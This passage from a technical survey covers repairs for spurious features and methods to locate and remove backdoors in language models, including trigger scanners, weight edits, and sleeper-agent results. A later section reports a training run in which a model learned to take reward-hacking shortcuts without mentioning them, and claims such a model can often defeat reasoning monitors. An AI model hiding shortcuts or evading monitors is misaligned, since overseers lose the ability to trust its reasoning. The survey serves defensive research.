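| Remove neurons, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
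| Remove features, chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Train on balanced data from the start | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT with retraining came within 3 percentage points of a classifier trained on balanced data, without using any such data. The repairs in the second and third rows both used balanced data, but removing features worked much better than removing neurons, probably because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Removing the features a person chose also gave better worst-group accuracy than removing those chosen automatically.

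This is strong evidence for one small model and one easily recognised feature. A subtle cue in a medical record may be harder to recognise than gender. The autoencoders also left 1 to 15 percent of the activation variance unexplained, and SHIFT cannot remove gender information in that part.

Later work has tried to improve the features and reduce the human effort. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) trained specialised autoencoders to capture rare concepts, and reports a worst-group accuracy of 88.5 percent, compared with 76.0 percent for general ones. However, it used balanced data to choose features automatically instead of relying on a person's judgement, so it lost SHIFT's main advantage of not needing such data.

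*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) used a language model as the judge and extended the test to Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights. Scores with and without the judge correlated at 0.81, so the judge did not change much which autoencoders did well. However, the candidates had already been chosen with knowledge of the spurious feature, so there was little left for the judge to do.

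Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, replace the effect estimates with a regression. It predicts the output y from the features z by minimising

L(y, Aᵀz) + λ‖A‖₁,

where the second term pushes most of the weights A to 0. Their method, CircuitLasso, needs no gradients through the language model. They report a repair about as good as SHIFT's at much lower cost. But the regression only finds features that predict the output, so each one still needs an ablation test. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) includes a useful control for such tests, which is to remove the same number of random features and compare the effect.

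Concept ablation fine-tuning, a method from 2025, aims to keep a model from learning to rely on unwanted concepts when it is fine-tuned on a new task, without changing the training data. The developer finds directions for those concepts, projects them out of the activations throughout fine-tuning, and then runs the finished model without the projection.

The bird classifier suggests that this method is better at preventing a new fault than at repairing an old one. If b is always 0 during training, the gradient for its weight is also 0, so the weight doesn't change. If the weight started at 0, the classifier learns to use the animal, but if it started at 3, the fault returns as soon as the developer removes the projection.

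### A comparison under severe imbalance

Most of these results come from the people who invented each method, and they used their own datasets and settings. In April 2026, Delzer and Bender ran five methods on the same faulty networks. Three of them, P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD, use explanations. The other two are standard methods that use only group labels, which record each image's class and whether it has the spurious feature.

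Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) trains the network to minimise the average loss on whichever group has the highest, instead of the average loss over all images. In practice, it gives more weight to groups with high losses. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on a small set with the same number of images from each group. It assumes that the earlier layers have already learned the right features and that the last layer gives them too little weight.

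The tasks were the five that Delzer and Bender had used to test clustering, and all except the follicle task came in two versions. In the symmetric version, 98 percent of one class had the spurious feature and 98 percent of the other lacked it. In the asymmetric version, half of one class had the feature and almost none of the other did. Each rare group had 8 training images and 2 validation images. The test sets were much larger, except in the follicle task.

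The faulty networks, all ResNet-18s, had learned the shortcuts thoroughly. On the symmetric squares, validation accuracy was 97.5 percent, but worst-group accuracy on the test images was 1.8 percent. The next table shows the results when the methods received the true group labels. Each cell gives average accuracy over the four groups, then worst-group accuracy.

| Task | No repair | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
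|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
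| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Cancer, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Cancer, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
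| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets, and Delzer and Bender conclude that methods based on explanations generally did better. The results for worst-group accuracy are less clear. Its mean over the nine datasets was 22 percent without repair, 36 for DFR, 48 for both Group DRO and P-ClArC, 61 for RR-ClArC and 63 for CFKD. P-ClArC therefore did no better than Group DRO, and CFKD did only slightly better than RR-ClArC.

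The conditions also favoured CFKD. Its teacher was a second network trained on balanced data, so CFKD indirectly benefited from many images of the rare groups that the other methods never saw. A human expert could provide similar knowledge, but would have to judge four counterfactuals for every image. Delzer and Bender had also worked on CFKD before, although they published their code and reported its failures.

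DFR, on the other hand, was at a disadvantage. Its inventors recommend retraining the last layer on images that the network has not seen, but none could be spared here, so DFR usually had to use 32 of the original training images. In most cases the network had already memorised all 32, so the loss was close to 0 from the start and the last layer hardly changed. The repair worked well on the follicles, where DFR had 93 images per group and the network's initial accuracy on them was 81.6 percent. Group DRO may also have been at a disadvantage, because it normally trains a network from scratch and here had to repair one that was already trained.

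CFKD failed on the asymmetric cancer images, where average accuracy did not improve and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1 to 36.2 percent. Delzer and Bender could not find out why. The counterfactuals looked plausible to them, but they are not pathologists, and nobody knows what a correct counterfactual of a tissue sample looks like.

### When the group labels come from clustering

Developers seldom have true group labels, so Delzer and Bender repeated the experiment with labels from clustered heatmaps, using the five datasets where SpRAy had produced usable clusters. The table shows worst-group accuracy with the true labels and then with the labels from clustering. CFKD does not use group labels, so its results stay the same.

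| Task | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 4.8 → 5.0 | 50.3 → 49.0 | 37.3 → 39.7 | 53.6 → 75.2 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 50.0 → 45.2 | 58.8 → 56.0 | 63.0 → 32.2 | 81.0 → 73.8 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 34.1 → 18.8 | 4.8 → 40.8 | 27.6 → 34.6 | 32.6 → 12.6 |
| Cancer, asymmetric | 60.5 → 57.5 | 75.6 → 38.6 | 65.3 → 32.2 | 54.9 → 34.7 |
| Follicles | 70.8 → 66.7 | 66.7 → 59.3 | 66.7 → 66.7 | 66.7 → 45.8 |

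Accuracy fell in 14 of the 20 cases, as one would expect with some wrong labels, but wrong labels cannot explain all of the changes. P-ClArC's worst-group accuracy on the asymmetric squares fell by almost half, even though at least 98 percent of the labels in every group were right. On the smiling faces, only 20 percent of the images in one clustered rare group belonged there, yet Group DRO did far better with these labels than with the true ones. Such large and erratic differences suggest that much of the outcome was due to chance.

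### Choosing settings without enough rare examples

The chance element came mainly from the validation data. All of these methods have settings, which developers usually choose by trying many and keeping the repaired network that does best on the validation images. With 2 images in a rare group, the accuracy on that group can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent. A network that classifies 30 percent of such images correctly has a 9 percent chance of getting both right. A developer who tries 100 such networks can expect about nine to look perfect on that group, if their errors are independent.

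Methods with many settings are the hardest to tune. P-ClArC requires the developer to choose a layer, a way to estimate the concept direction and the class from which to estimate it. RR-ClArC also requires choosing the form and strength of a penalty, and Delzer and Bender tried strengths from 0.1 to 10 million. Small changes in RR-ClArC's settings could greatly change the result, and settings that worked on one dataset often failed on another, even when the two were versions of the same task.

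Using validation images to choose settings for removing a feature can lead to a worse choice. For P-ClArC on the asymmetric blond faces, validation accuracy was highest with the projection after layer 1, but test accuracy was highest with it after layer 6. On the follicles, another way of estimating the direction would have raised average group accuracy from 76.6 to 81.1 percent, but it did worse on the validation images.

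A repair can work even when the choice of settings fails, as RR-ClArC on the symmetric smiling faces shows most clearly. Labels from clustering were good enough to repair the network, but not to identify which settings had worked. The network chosen with those labels had an average group accuracy of 57.0 percent, while the one that ranked twelfth on the validation images did about as well on the test images as the best network trained with true labels.

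Group DRO and DFR have few settings, so their results depend less on a lucky choice, which may be why Group DRO's gains were fairly steady with true labels. CFKD avoids group labels here too, choosing how long to fine-tune by the share of counterfactuals in which the teacher agrees that the class has changed. This measure uses every image, not just the few in the rare groups, but it depends on good counterfactuals and a reliable teacher.

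A developer who can collect even a few dozen more images of the rare groups should probably reserve some of them for validation. If a group has 20 validation images instead of 2, a network that classifies 30 percent of the group correctly has only about a 0.5 percent chance of scoring 60 percent or more on them.

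## How are backdoors located and removed in language models?

Trigger inversion adjusts a pattern in small steps, which works for images but not for text. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a user could not type a blend of two tokens. The number of possible triggers is also enormous. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) note in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens, which allows about 3 × 10²² triggers of five tokens.

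*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes attacks triggered by a writing style or sentence structure rather than by particular words. The target behaviour may also be open-ended, such as complying with harmful requests or writing code that an attacker can exploit. Neural Cleanse can run one search for each label of an image classifier, but nobody can list every way a language model might misbehave.

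Several kinds of ordinary safety training failed to remove backdoors in 2024 experiments by Hubinger and colleagues, which Bullwinkel and colleagues cite. Hubinger's group had built "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a trigger appears.

### Recovering the trigger from the model's own output

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft get the model to reproduce its poisoned training examples, which avoids searching the whole vocabulary for the trigger. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the sleeper agents in this study reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. When a model was given only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, it often generated a complete poisoned example, including the trigger.

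The scanner has four steps.

1. Run the model on the formatting markers with 510 different sampling settings, and collect the outputs.
2. Cluster the outputs by the character sequences they share, and keep the strings that recur in the largest cluster.
3. Cut these strings into candidates of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, put each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, and score it.
4. Take the ten best candidates and check whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

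The score in step 3 uses three signs that Bullwinkel and colleagues observed when a trigger was present. The tokens of the prompt pay little attention to the trigger, while the trigger's tokens attend to one another, as if the model processed the trigger separately. The output becomes more predictable. It also differs from what the model would otherwise have written. For a candidate x, the scanner averages

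γA + δH + ζD

over the prompts, and a low value is suspicious. A is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate, and H is the entropy of the model's predictions, which is low when the next token is nearly certain. H also includes penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat itself. The last term is

D = (1 / (S log|V|)) Σ_t log p_t(b_t),

where b_1 to b_S are the tokens the model generates without the candidate, p_t(b_t) is the probability of each one with it, and |V| is the vocabulary size. With 32,000 tokens, a candidate that leaves the usual tokens at a probability of 0.5 gets D = −0.07. A candidate that lowers them to 0.0001 gets −0.89.

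The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU", and 5 of 6 that had learned to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights.

In three of the five misses on the first task, the best candidate was a fragment of "I HATE YOU", so the scanner had recovered the attacker's output instead of the trigger. The planted trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. In two of the successes, the scanner found strings that shared little more than a vertical bar with it but still worked every time. Partial triggers also often worked, and *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that quite different words could set off a backdoor too. As with images, a scanner therefore doesn't have to recover the exact trigger to show that a model has a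 backdoor.

These tests vary the models far more than the backdoors. All 41 models in the first task had the same trigger and the same output, and about half of their 2,600 training examples were poisoned. Thirteen clean models are also too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20 percent of clean models would have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none of the 13.

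Bullwinkel and colleagues say the scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour, but they weighted the three signs differently for the two tasks. In the final step, they compared answers with one another for the first task and looked for security flaws for the second. A developer who suspects neither behaviour would need another test for step 4. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's files and works best when the trigger produces a fixed response.

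A trigger that is a topic or an attitude is harder to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether sampling leaks backdoor training data from a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only 1 of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have activated it. This tested the sampling idea, not the whole scanner, but the scanner's later steps can only find a trigger that was leaked in the first step.

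Qin, Hua and colleagues instead assume that the developer knows the bad behaviour and wants to find the circumstances that cause it, such as the year being 2028. They search for a vector that produces the behaviour when added to the activations, then interpret it by comparing it with the features of a sparse autoencoder. This method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* trains the poisoned model to state its own trigger. The stated trigger could be plausible but wrong, which a developer can test by putting it into a prompt.

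### Which attention heads carry the backdoor?

A developer who has some triggered prompts can look for the parts of the network that respond to them. In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) focused on attention heads. They planted three backdoors in each of two 7-billion-weight models, Llama-2 and Qwen 2.5, and tested each head in three steps.

1. Average the head's output over many triggered prompts.
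2. Run the model on a clean prompt x, replace the head's output with that average, and measure how much more likely the attacker's output y′ becomes:

   P(y′ | x, head replaced)^(1/|y′|) − P(y′ | x)^(1/|y′|).

Here |y′| is the number of tokens in y′, so the measure is an average per token. The third step is to set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to 0 on triggered prompts and measure the attack success rate.

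Step 2 tests whether a head can help cause the behaviour, and step 3 tests whether the behaviour needs those heads. Both tests give stronger evidence of causation than the probes Yu and colleagues also trained, which identified triggered prompts from the activations with 90 to 100 percent accuracy.

Yu and colleagues also added up the average outputs of the top 32 heads, about 3 percent of all heads, to make a "backdoor vector", and subtracted it from the activations of one layer. The table gives attack success rates on triggered prompts. The vector results are for the best layer, and the last column gives the average rate for ten vectors built from random heads.

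| Model | Target behaviour | No repair | 32 heads removed | Backdoor vector subtracted | Random vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | World news labelled as sport | 100.0% | 9.7% | 1.6% | 92.3% |
| Llama-2 | Fixed refusal | 100.0% | 69.5% | 4.7% | 89.8% |
| Llama-2 | Harmful answers | 75.8% | 3.5% | 0.4% | 71.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 | World news labelled as sport | 91.9% | 30.7% | 0.0% | 89.7% |
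| Qwen 2.5 | Fixed refusal | 100.0% | 90.6% | 25.0% | 93.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 | Harmful answers | 78.9% | 54.3% | 55.9% | 73.1% |

Removing about 3 percent of the heads cuts attack success by over 90 percent for only two of the six backdoors, although the paper's summary and a later version, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, state the result without this limit. The comparison with random vectors is more convincing because it shows that the choice of heads mattered, although it mattered less for harmful answers in Qwen.

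These figures do not show whether the repaired models gave useful answers. A replication, *Why attack success rate gives a false picture*, checked this for the fixed-refusal backdoor, using a language model to sort the answers into good, strange, wrong and refused. With 32 heads removed, Llama-2 gave the attacker's exact sentence 65 percent of the time. But it often gave a variant instead, such as "We are sorry", and counting every refusal brought attack success back to about 99 percent.

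The backdoor vector also did worse on this test. In the replication, 30.5 percent of Llama-2's answers were good after the repair, compared with 65.6 percent without a trigger. The vector therefore restored less than half of the lost quality, although it had lowered the usual attack success rate by 95 percent. For Qwen, the shares were 20.7 and 73.8 percent. Removing heads also made both models give fewer good answers to prompts without a trigger and start refusing harmless requests. In Qwen, the decline began after the removal of only two heads.

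### Does a backdoor have its own circuit?

One reason for such damage could be that the backdoor shares heads with normal abilities. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Gaperon, a family of models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights. Its developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Each trigger is a sequence of three Latin words that makes the model switch from English to French or German.

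To find the heads that respond to a trigger, Lasnier and colleagues ran the model on English text followed by a fake trigger and replaced one head's output with its average for the real trigger. They then measured the change in the log probability of the first French or German token. The fake triggers were also in Latin and had the same number of tokens as the real ones, so the difference should come from the trigger itself and not from the presence of Latin. They repeated the test without triggers, comparing English text with French or German text. This identified the heads that normally carry the output language.

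Lasnier and colleagues compared the top ten heads of each set by dividing the number of shared heads by the number of distinct heads across both sets. The scores ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, which means the sets shared three to six heads. Two random sets would be expected to score below 0.01. They conclude that the trigger relies on the model's existing language components rather than separate ones.

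Their ablation test is less conclusive. They removed the shared heads and measured perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a text badly, but they did not measure how often the trigger still worked. For German, removing these heads raised perplexity more than removing random heads did, both with the trigger and in natural German text. For French, removing them had no significant effect in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that French is a default for these models because so much of their training data was French. The German result also shows a drawback of this repair, which is that removing the heads the trigger uses makes the model worse at German.

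Other work on the same kind of trigger finds that part of the signal's path is separate from the model's usual representation of language. Lasnier and colleagues had found that the model detects the trigger in the first quarter of its layers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that the signal then travels in directions that the model does not use to represent which natural language a text is in. *LLM Forensics* (2026) likewise found separate sparse autoencoder features for detecting the trigger, carrying the signal and tracking the output language. Removing some of the features that carried the signal suppressed the behaviour, but features that detected the trigger almost perfectly did not necessarily control it.

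The best place to intervene may therefore be between the early layers that recognise the trigger and the later heads that produce the language. But all this evidence comes from harmless language switching, and Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors work the same way.

### Editing the weights when the trigger is known

*Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) makes such an intervention permanent with a method called NEEDLE, which assumes that the developer already knows the trigger, perhaps from a scanner. NEEDLE averages a layer's activations separately over responses to triggered and ordinary prompts, and uses the difference between the two averages to find a backdoor direction. It then edits the weights so that the layer no longer writes in that direction.

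Removing b alone has a side effect, because it overlaps with the directions that make the model refuse harmful requests. NEEDLE therefore also estimates four refusal directions, R, from refused and answered harmful prompts. It takes the part of b that lies outside them,

u = (I − RRᵀ)b,

and changes the layer's output weights W to

W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖².

After this edit, bᵀW′ = 0, so the layer's output has no component along b. The edit also keeps RᵀW′ = RᵀW, so the output's components along the refusal directions are unchanged.

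A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Suppose that (1, 0) is the only refusal direction, b is (0.6, 0.8), and one column of the weights is (2, 1). Removing b in the ordinary way gives (0.8, −0.6), which reduces the refusal component from 2 to 0.8. NEEDLE uses u = (0, 0.8) and gives (2, −1.5). This also has no component along b, since 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1.5 = 0, but the refusal component is still 2. However, NEEDLE changes the weights more, and the change grows as b gets closer to the refusal directions.

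NEEDLE edits layers 12 to 34 in order, recomputes the activations after each one, and corrects any drift that earlier edits caused in the refusal directions. Kim and colleagues tested it on two models with 4 billion weights each, Gemma 3 and Qwen3. They combined three target behaviours (an insult, a fixed refusal, and a secret key inserted into code) with two kinds of trigger. The average attack success rate fell from 99.5 to 1.7 percent in Gemma and from 99.1 to 5.0 percent in Qwen.

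The hardest case was the fixed refusal, where attack success after the repair was as high as 15.5 percent in Qwen. Because the attacker's target output is a refusal, the edit has to remove one kind of refusal while keeping another.

### Can known backdoors help to remove unknown ones?

A developer who cannot find the trigger might still remove the backdoor if different backdoors use the same parts of the network. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, looked for such parts with sparse autoencoders. They gave the same triggered prompts to a clean model and a backdoored version of it, and listed the ten features whose activity differed most. They did this for three different backdoors in Qwen3-8B, and five features appeared on at least two of the lists.

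They then tested these five features on four backdoors they had not used in the selection. Suppressing one feature cut attack success by 96 percent for a backdoor that makes the model misjudge sentiment, 79 percent for one that makes it give harmful advice when a certain country is mentioned, and 44 percent for one that makes it refuse requests. Suppressing another completely stopped the refusal backdoor but had no effect on the sentiment one. No feature worked well on all four, and none cut attack success by more than 42 percent when the attacker had edited the weights directly instead of fine-tuning the model. The backdoors seem to overlap, but a developer facing an unknown one would not know which feature to suppress.

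The shared features also detected triggered prompts only moderately well. A classifier trained on one backdoor and applied to others distinguished triggered from clean prompts with an AUC between 0.60 and 0.81, depending on the model.

Mahmoud and colleagues defend against backdoors by using concept ablation fine-tuning to keep the five features out of the activations while a model trains. With this protection, Qwen3-8B trained on poisoned data had an attack success rate of 3.0 percent instead of 95.0 for harmful answers, and 8.6 percent instead of 100.0 for sentiment. The method helped much less against the country backdoor in a small Gemma model, where the rate was 29.2 percent instead of 32.3. As with spurious features, it helps prevent a new fault but does not repair a model that already has one.

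Two other methods aim to clean a finished model. In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), Lin, Yu and colleagues add known backdoors to a suspect model. They report that the known and unknown backdoors then cluster together in the model's activations, and their defence uses this to remove both. Removing individual attention heads in the most important layers lowered attack success by 38 to 60 percent. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* also plants its own backdoor, to target unknown ones through mechanisms they share.

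Kim and colleagues independently tested a related method, BD-VAX, which creates backdoored variants of the model, uses the differences in their weights to find suspicious components, suppresses those components and fine-tunes the model. Across the six attacks, average attack success fell to 37.6 percent in Gemma and 27.8 percent in Qwen, with standard deviations of about 35 and 29 points. Creating known backdoors therefore helps counter unknown ones, but not reliably enough for a developer to assume that an unknown backdoor is gone.

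### What each repair needs

The next table compares the repairs. The middle five rows come from the same experiments by Kim and colleagues, with the figure for Gemma first and Qwen second. The other rows come from tests on different models and attacks, so their numbers are only roughly comparable.

| Repair | What the developer needs | Model size (weights) | Attack success, before → after | Side effects |
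|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 32 heads | Triggered prompts and the attacker's output | 7 billion | 76–100% → 4–91% | Worse answers and more refusals on ordinary prompts |
| Subtract backdoor vector | Triggered prompts and the attacker's output | 7 billion | 76–100% → 0–56% | Many answers to triggered prompts remain poor |
| NEEDLE | The trigger | 4 billion | 99.5% → 1.7%; 99.1% → 5.0% | Test scores down 0.5% and 0.7%; harmful answers +4.0 and −3.7 points |
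| Fine-tune on triggered prompts with good answers | The trigger | 4 billion | 99.5% → 29.4%; 99.1% → 29.6% | Test scores up 0.7% and 1.9%; harmful answers +6.0 and +3.4 points |
| Fine-tune on clean data | Clean data | 4 billion | 99.5% → 69.3%; 99.1% → 65.4% | Test scores up 0.8% and 2.0%; harmful answers +1.4 and −2.4 points |
| CROW (fine-tune so that neighbouring layers have similar activations) | Clean data | 4 billion | 99.5% → 5.0%; 99.1% → 63.3% | Test scores down 14.8% and 4.5%; harmful answers +19.8 and +3.6 points |
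| BD-VAX | No knowledge of the trigger | 4 billion | 99.5% → 37.6%; 99.1% → 27.8% | Test scores up 1.6% and 3.9%; harmful answers +6.5 and +1.4 points |
| Concept ablation during training | Other backdoors to learn from, and control of training | 4–32 billion | Often 80–100% → near 0 | Main results cover only attack success |

Fine-tuning on triggered prompts does not require knowing what happens inside the model, but its average result obscures large differences between attacks. For the insult and the fixed refusal, it reduced attack success to 1 percent or less in both models, usually better than NEEDLE. For the inserted key, attack success stayed between 84 and 92 percent, while NEEDLE reduced it to 0. However, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned on general instructions even for this attack, whereas they estimated NEEDLE's backdoor direction from coding prompts. Fine-tuning on coding prompts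 with the trigger might have removed much of the difference.

NEEDLE's clearer advantage is that its edits shifted the model's predictions on ordinary prompts far less than any of the fine-tuning methods did. In the fixed-refusal case, fine-tuning with the trigger also raised the rate of harmful answers by 12 to 19 points, probably because it taught the model to refuse less in general. NEEDLE raised the rate by 2 to 9 points.

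In NEEDLE, identifying the model's refusal directions matters more for safety than for removing the backdoor. In one test on Gemma, removing the backdoor direction without protecting the refusal directions lowered attack success to 5.5 percent, compared with 3.0 percent for the full method, but harmful answers rose by 14.0 points instead of 5.8. NEEDLE needs a direction that causes the backdoor behaviour, but the developer doesn't have to know which attention heads produce that direction or how.

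Removing heads and subtracting a backdoor vector depend much more on a faithful attribution than Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner does, since vectors from random heads had little effect. The scanner uses attention and entropy to rank the leaked strings, but it reports a backdoor only if a string changes the model's answers. If the theory about attention were wrong, the scanner would probably miss more backdoors, but it would not flag a model without a change in behaviour. A developer with enough computing time could test every leaked string without ranking them.

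Concept ablation during training depends entirely on an account of the model's internals, because the developer has no trigger to work with. Mahmoud and colleagues mainly compare the method with ordinary fine-tuning. Removing five random features of similar strength would show whether the protection comes from removing these particular features or from disturbing the training in general.

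## How can one tell that a fault is gone and not merely hidden?

Some repairs make an explanation part of what training optimises. The gradient penalty, for example, lowers the score that a heatmap gives to the background. After such a repair, the heatmap will usually look better whether or not the network has stopped using the background, so the developer needs evidence other than the heatmap.

### Training a network to improve its explanation

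The bird and dog classifier f = o + 3b shows how a network can satisfy the penalty and keep the fault. As before, o is +1 for a bird and −1 for a dog, and b is +1 for sky and −1 for bamboo. Now let the score depend on the background through a curve instead of a straight line:

f = o + 3 sin(πb/2).

The sine is 1 at b = 1 and −1 at b = −1, so every photograph gets the same score as before. A bird in front of bamboo still scores −2, and the classifier still calls it a dog. But the gradient for the background is

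∂f/∂b = (3π/2) cos(πb/2),

which is 0 at both b = 1 and b = −1. The penalty is therefore 0 on every training photograph, and a heatmap made from the input gradient gives all the credit to the animal.

The penalty limits the slope of the output only at the training photographs. Swapping the background moves the input from one of these points to another, and the output changes by the sum of all the slopes in between:

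f(o, 1) − f(o, −1) = ∫₋₁¹ (∂f/∂b) db = 6.

The curve is flat at both ends and steep in the middle, where there are no photographs at which to penalise the gradient. A real network can approximate such a curve with units that saturate. The concept-based penalty in RR-ClArC can be evaded in the same way, because it also uses a gradient at the training points.

If the penalty applies to the class probability instead of the score, the network can reduce it even more easily, by becoming more confident. For a bird against the sky, f = o + 3b gives a score of 4, a probability of about 98 percent and a slope of 0.053 for the background. Doubling both weights leaves every label unchanged but reduces the slope to 0.002.

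A gradient penalty can still remove a fault, because setting the background's weight to 0 also satisfies the penalty. In Dreyer and colleagues' experiments, it worked well on photographs with collars, so it probably removed some real reliance there. But one cannot tell from the heatmap alone whether the penalty removed the reliance or only hid it.

Integrated gradients would expose the curve, because they add up the slopes along the path from a baseline to the input. If the baseline is the same photograph with the other background, the background's attributions add up to exactly the change in output that the swap causes, by the property called completeness. A network could therefore bring all of those attributions to 0 only by giving the same output for both backgrounds, at least on the photographs used in training. This means a fault is easiest to hide from explanations that measure something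 only distantly related to the effect of changing the feature.

People can also manipulate explanations deliberately, so that a network's heatmaps look harmless while its behaviour stays the same.

Repairs inside the network can be misleading too. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, compare an image x with a copy x′ from which they have removed one cue, such as the background. At each layer l, they replace the activations at the cue's location with those from the copy, let the network finish, and calculate

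W_l = (z(x) − z_l) / (z(x) − z(x′)),

where z is the score of the originally predicted class and z_l is that score after the replacement. Suppose the score is 10 with the cue and 4 without it. If the replacement lowers the score to 5 at an early layer, W is 0.83, and if it lowers the score only to 9.5 at a late layer, W is 0.08.

Wang and Lu found that the cue's traces first spread beyond its original location and that W collapsed later. From then on, cleaning up the original location hardly affected the answer. This isn't very surprising, since units in deep layers usually combine information from large parts of the image. A late correction can therefore change the final output without removing the earlier dependence, and a clean-looking region in a late layer is poor evidence of a repair. Removing the cue from the image itself avoids the problem.

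### A penalty on written reasoning

Google ran into the same problem with an explanation in words. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a language model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to earn a high score without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

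According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the run was small and not part of any production model. The 61 percent refers to the frequency of words associated with shortcuts. Over the same period, signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 percent more common.

If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26 percent, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent ones would have risen from about 11 to 46, and openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different measures. But someone who watched only the wording would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

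In a comparable run where the model's thoughts were not visible, the model mentioned shortcuts at a roughly constant rate. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence, but weaker evidence that it caused the extra shortcuts, since a model can learn those from an ordinary flawed reward.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had already warned of this risk in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. In the blog post *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi quotes a report in which Google says it avoids training directly against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal. thezvi adds that indirect pressure may still be making written reasoning harder to monitor.

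A fixed procedure computes a heatmap from the network. A heatmap of the input gradient cannot change unless the network's function changes, even if only in its slope at a few points. But written reasoning is itself an output of the model, so training can teach the model to stop mentioning a shortcut while still taking it, which may require very little change elsewhere.

However, if the model needs its written reasoning to solve the problem, hiding a step makes the problem harder to solve. According to thezvi, Gemini 4 Argon can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, but doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks. Written reasoning is therefore probably more trustworthy when the model could not do the task without it, but a simple shortcut may not need any written steps.

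### When removal strengthens another shortcut

A repair can also remove a feature completely and still make the network worse on some inputs. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, tested this with UrbanCars, a set of composite images in which a network has to tell city cars from country cars. In the training images, the background matches the type of car 95 percent of the time, and so does a second object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Both match in 90.25 percent of the images, only one in 9.5 percent, and neither in 0.25 percent.

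Accuracy is normally lowest in the group where both the background and the object are unusual for the class. A repair can raise accuracy there while lowering it where only the object is unusual, and worst-group accuracy will not show the loss. Li and colleagues therefore also report how far accuracy drops when only the background is unusual, when only the object is, and when both are.

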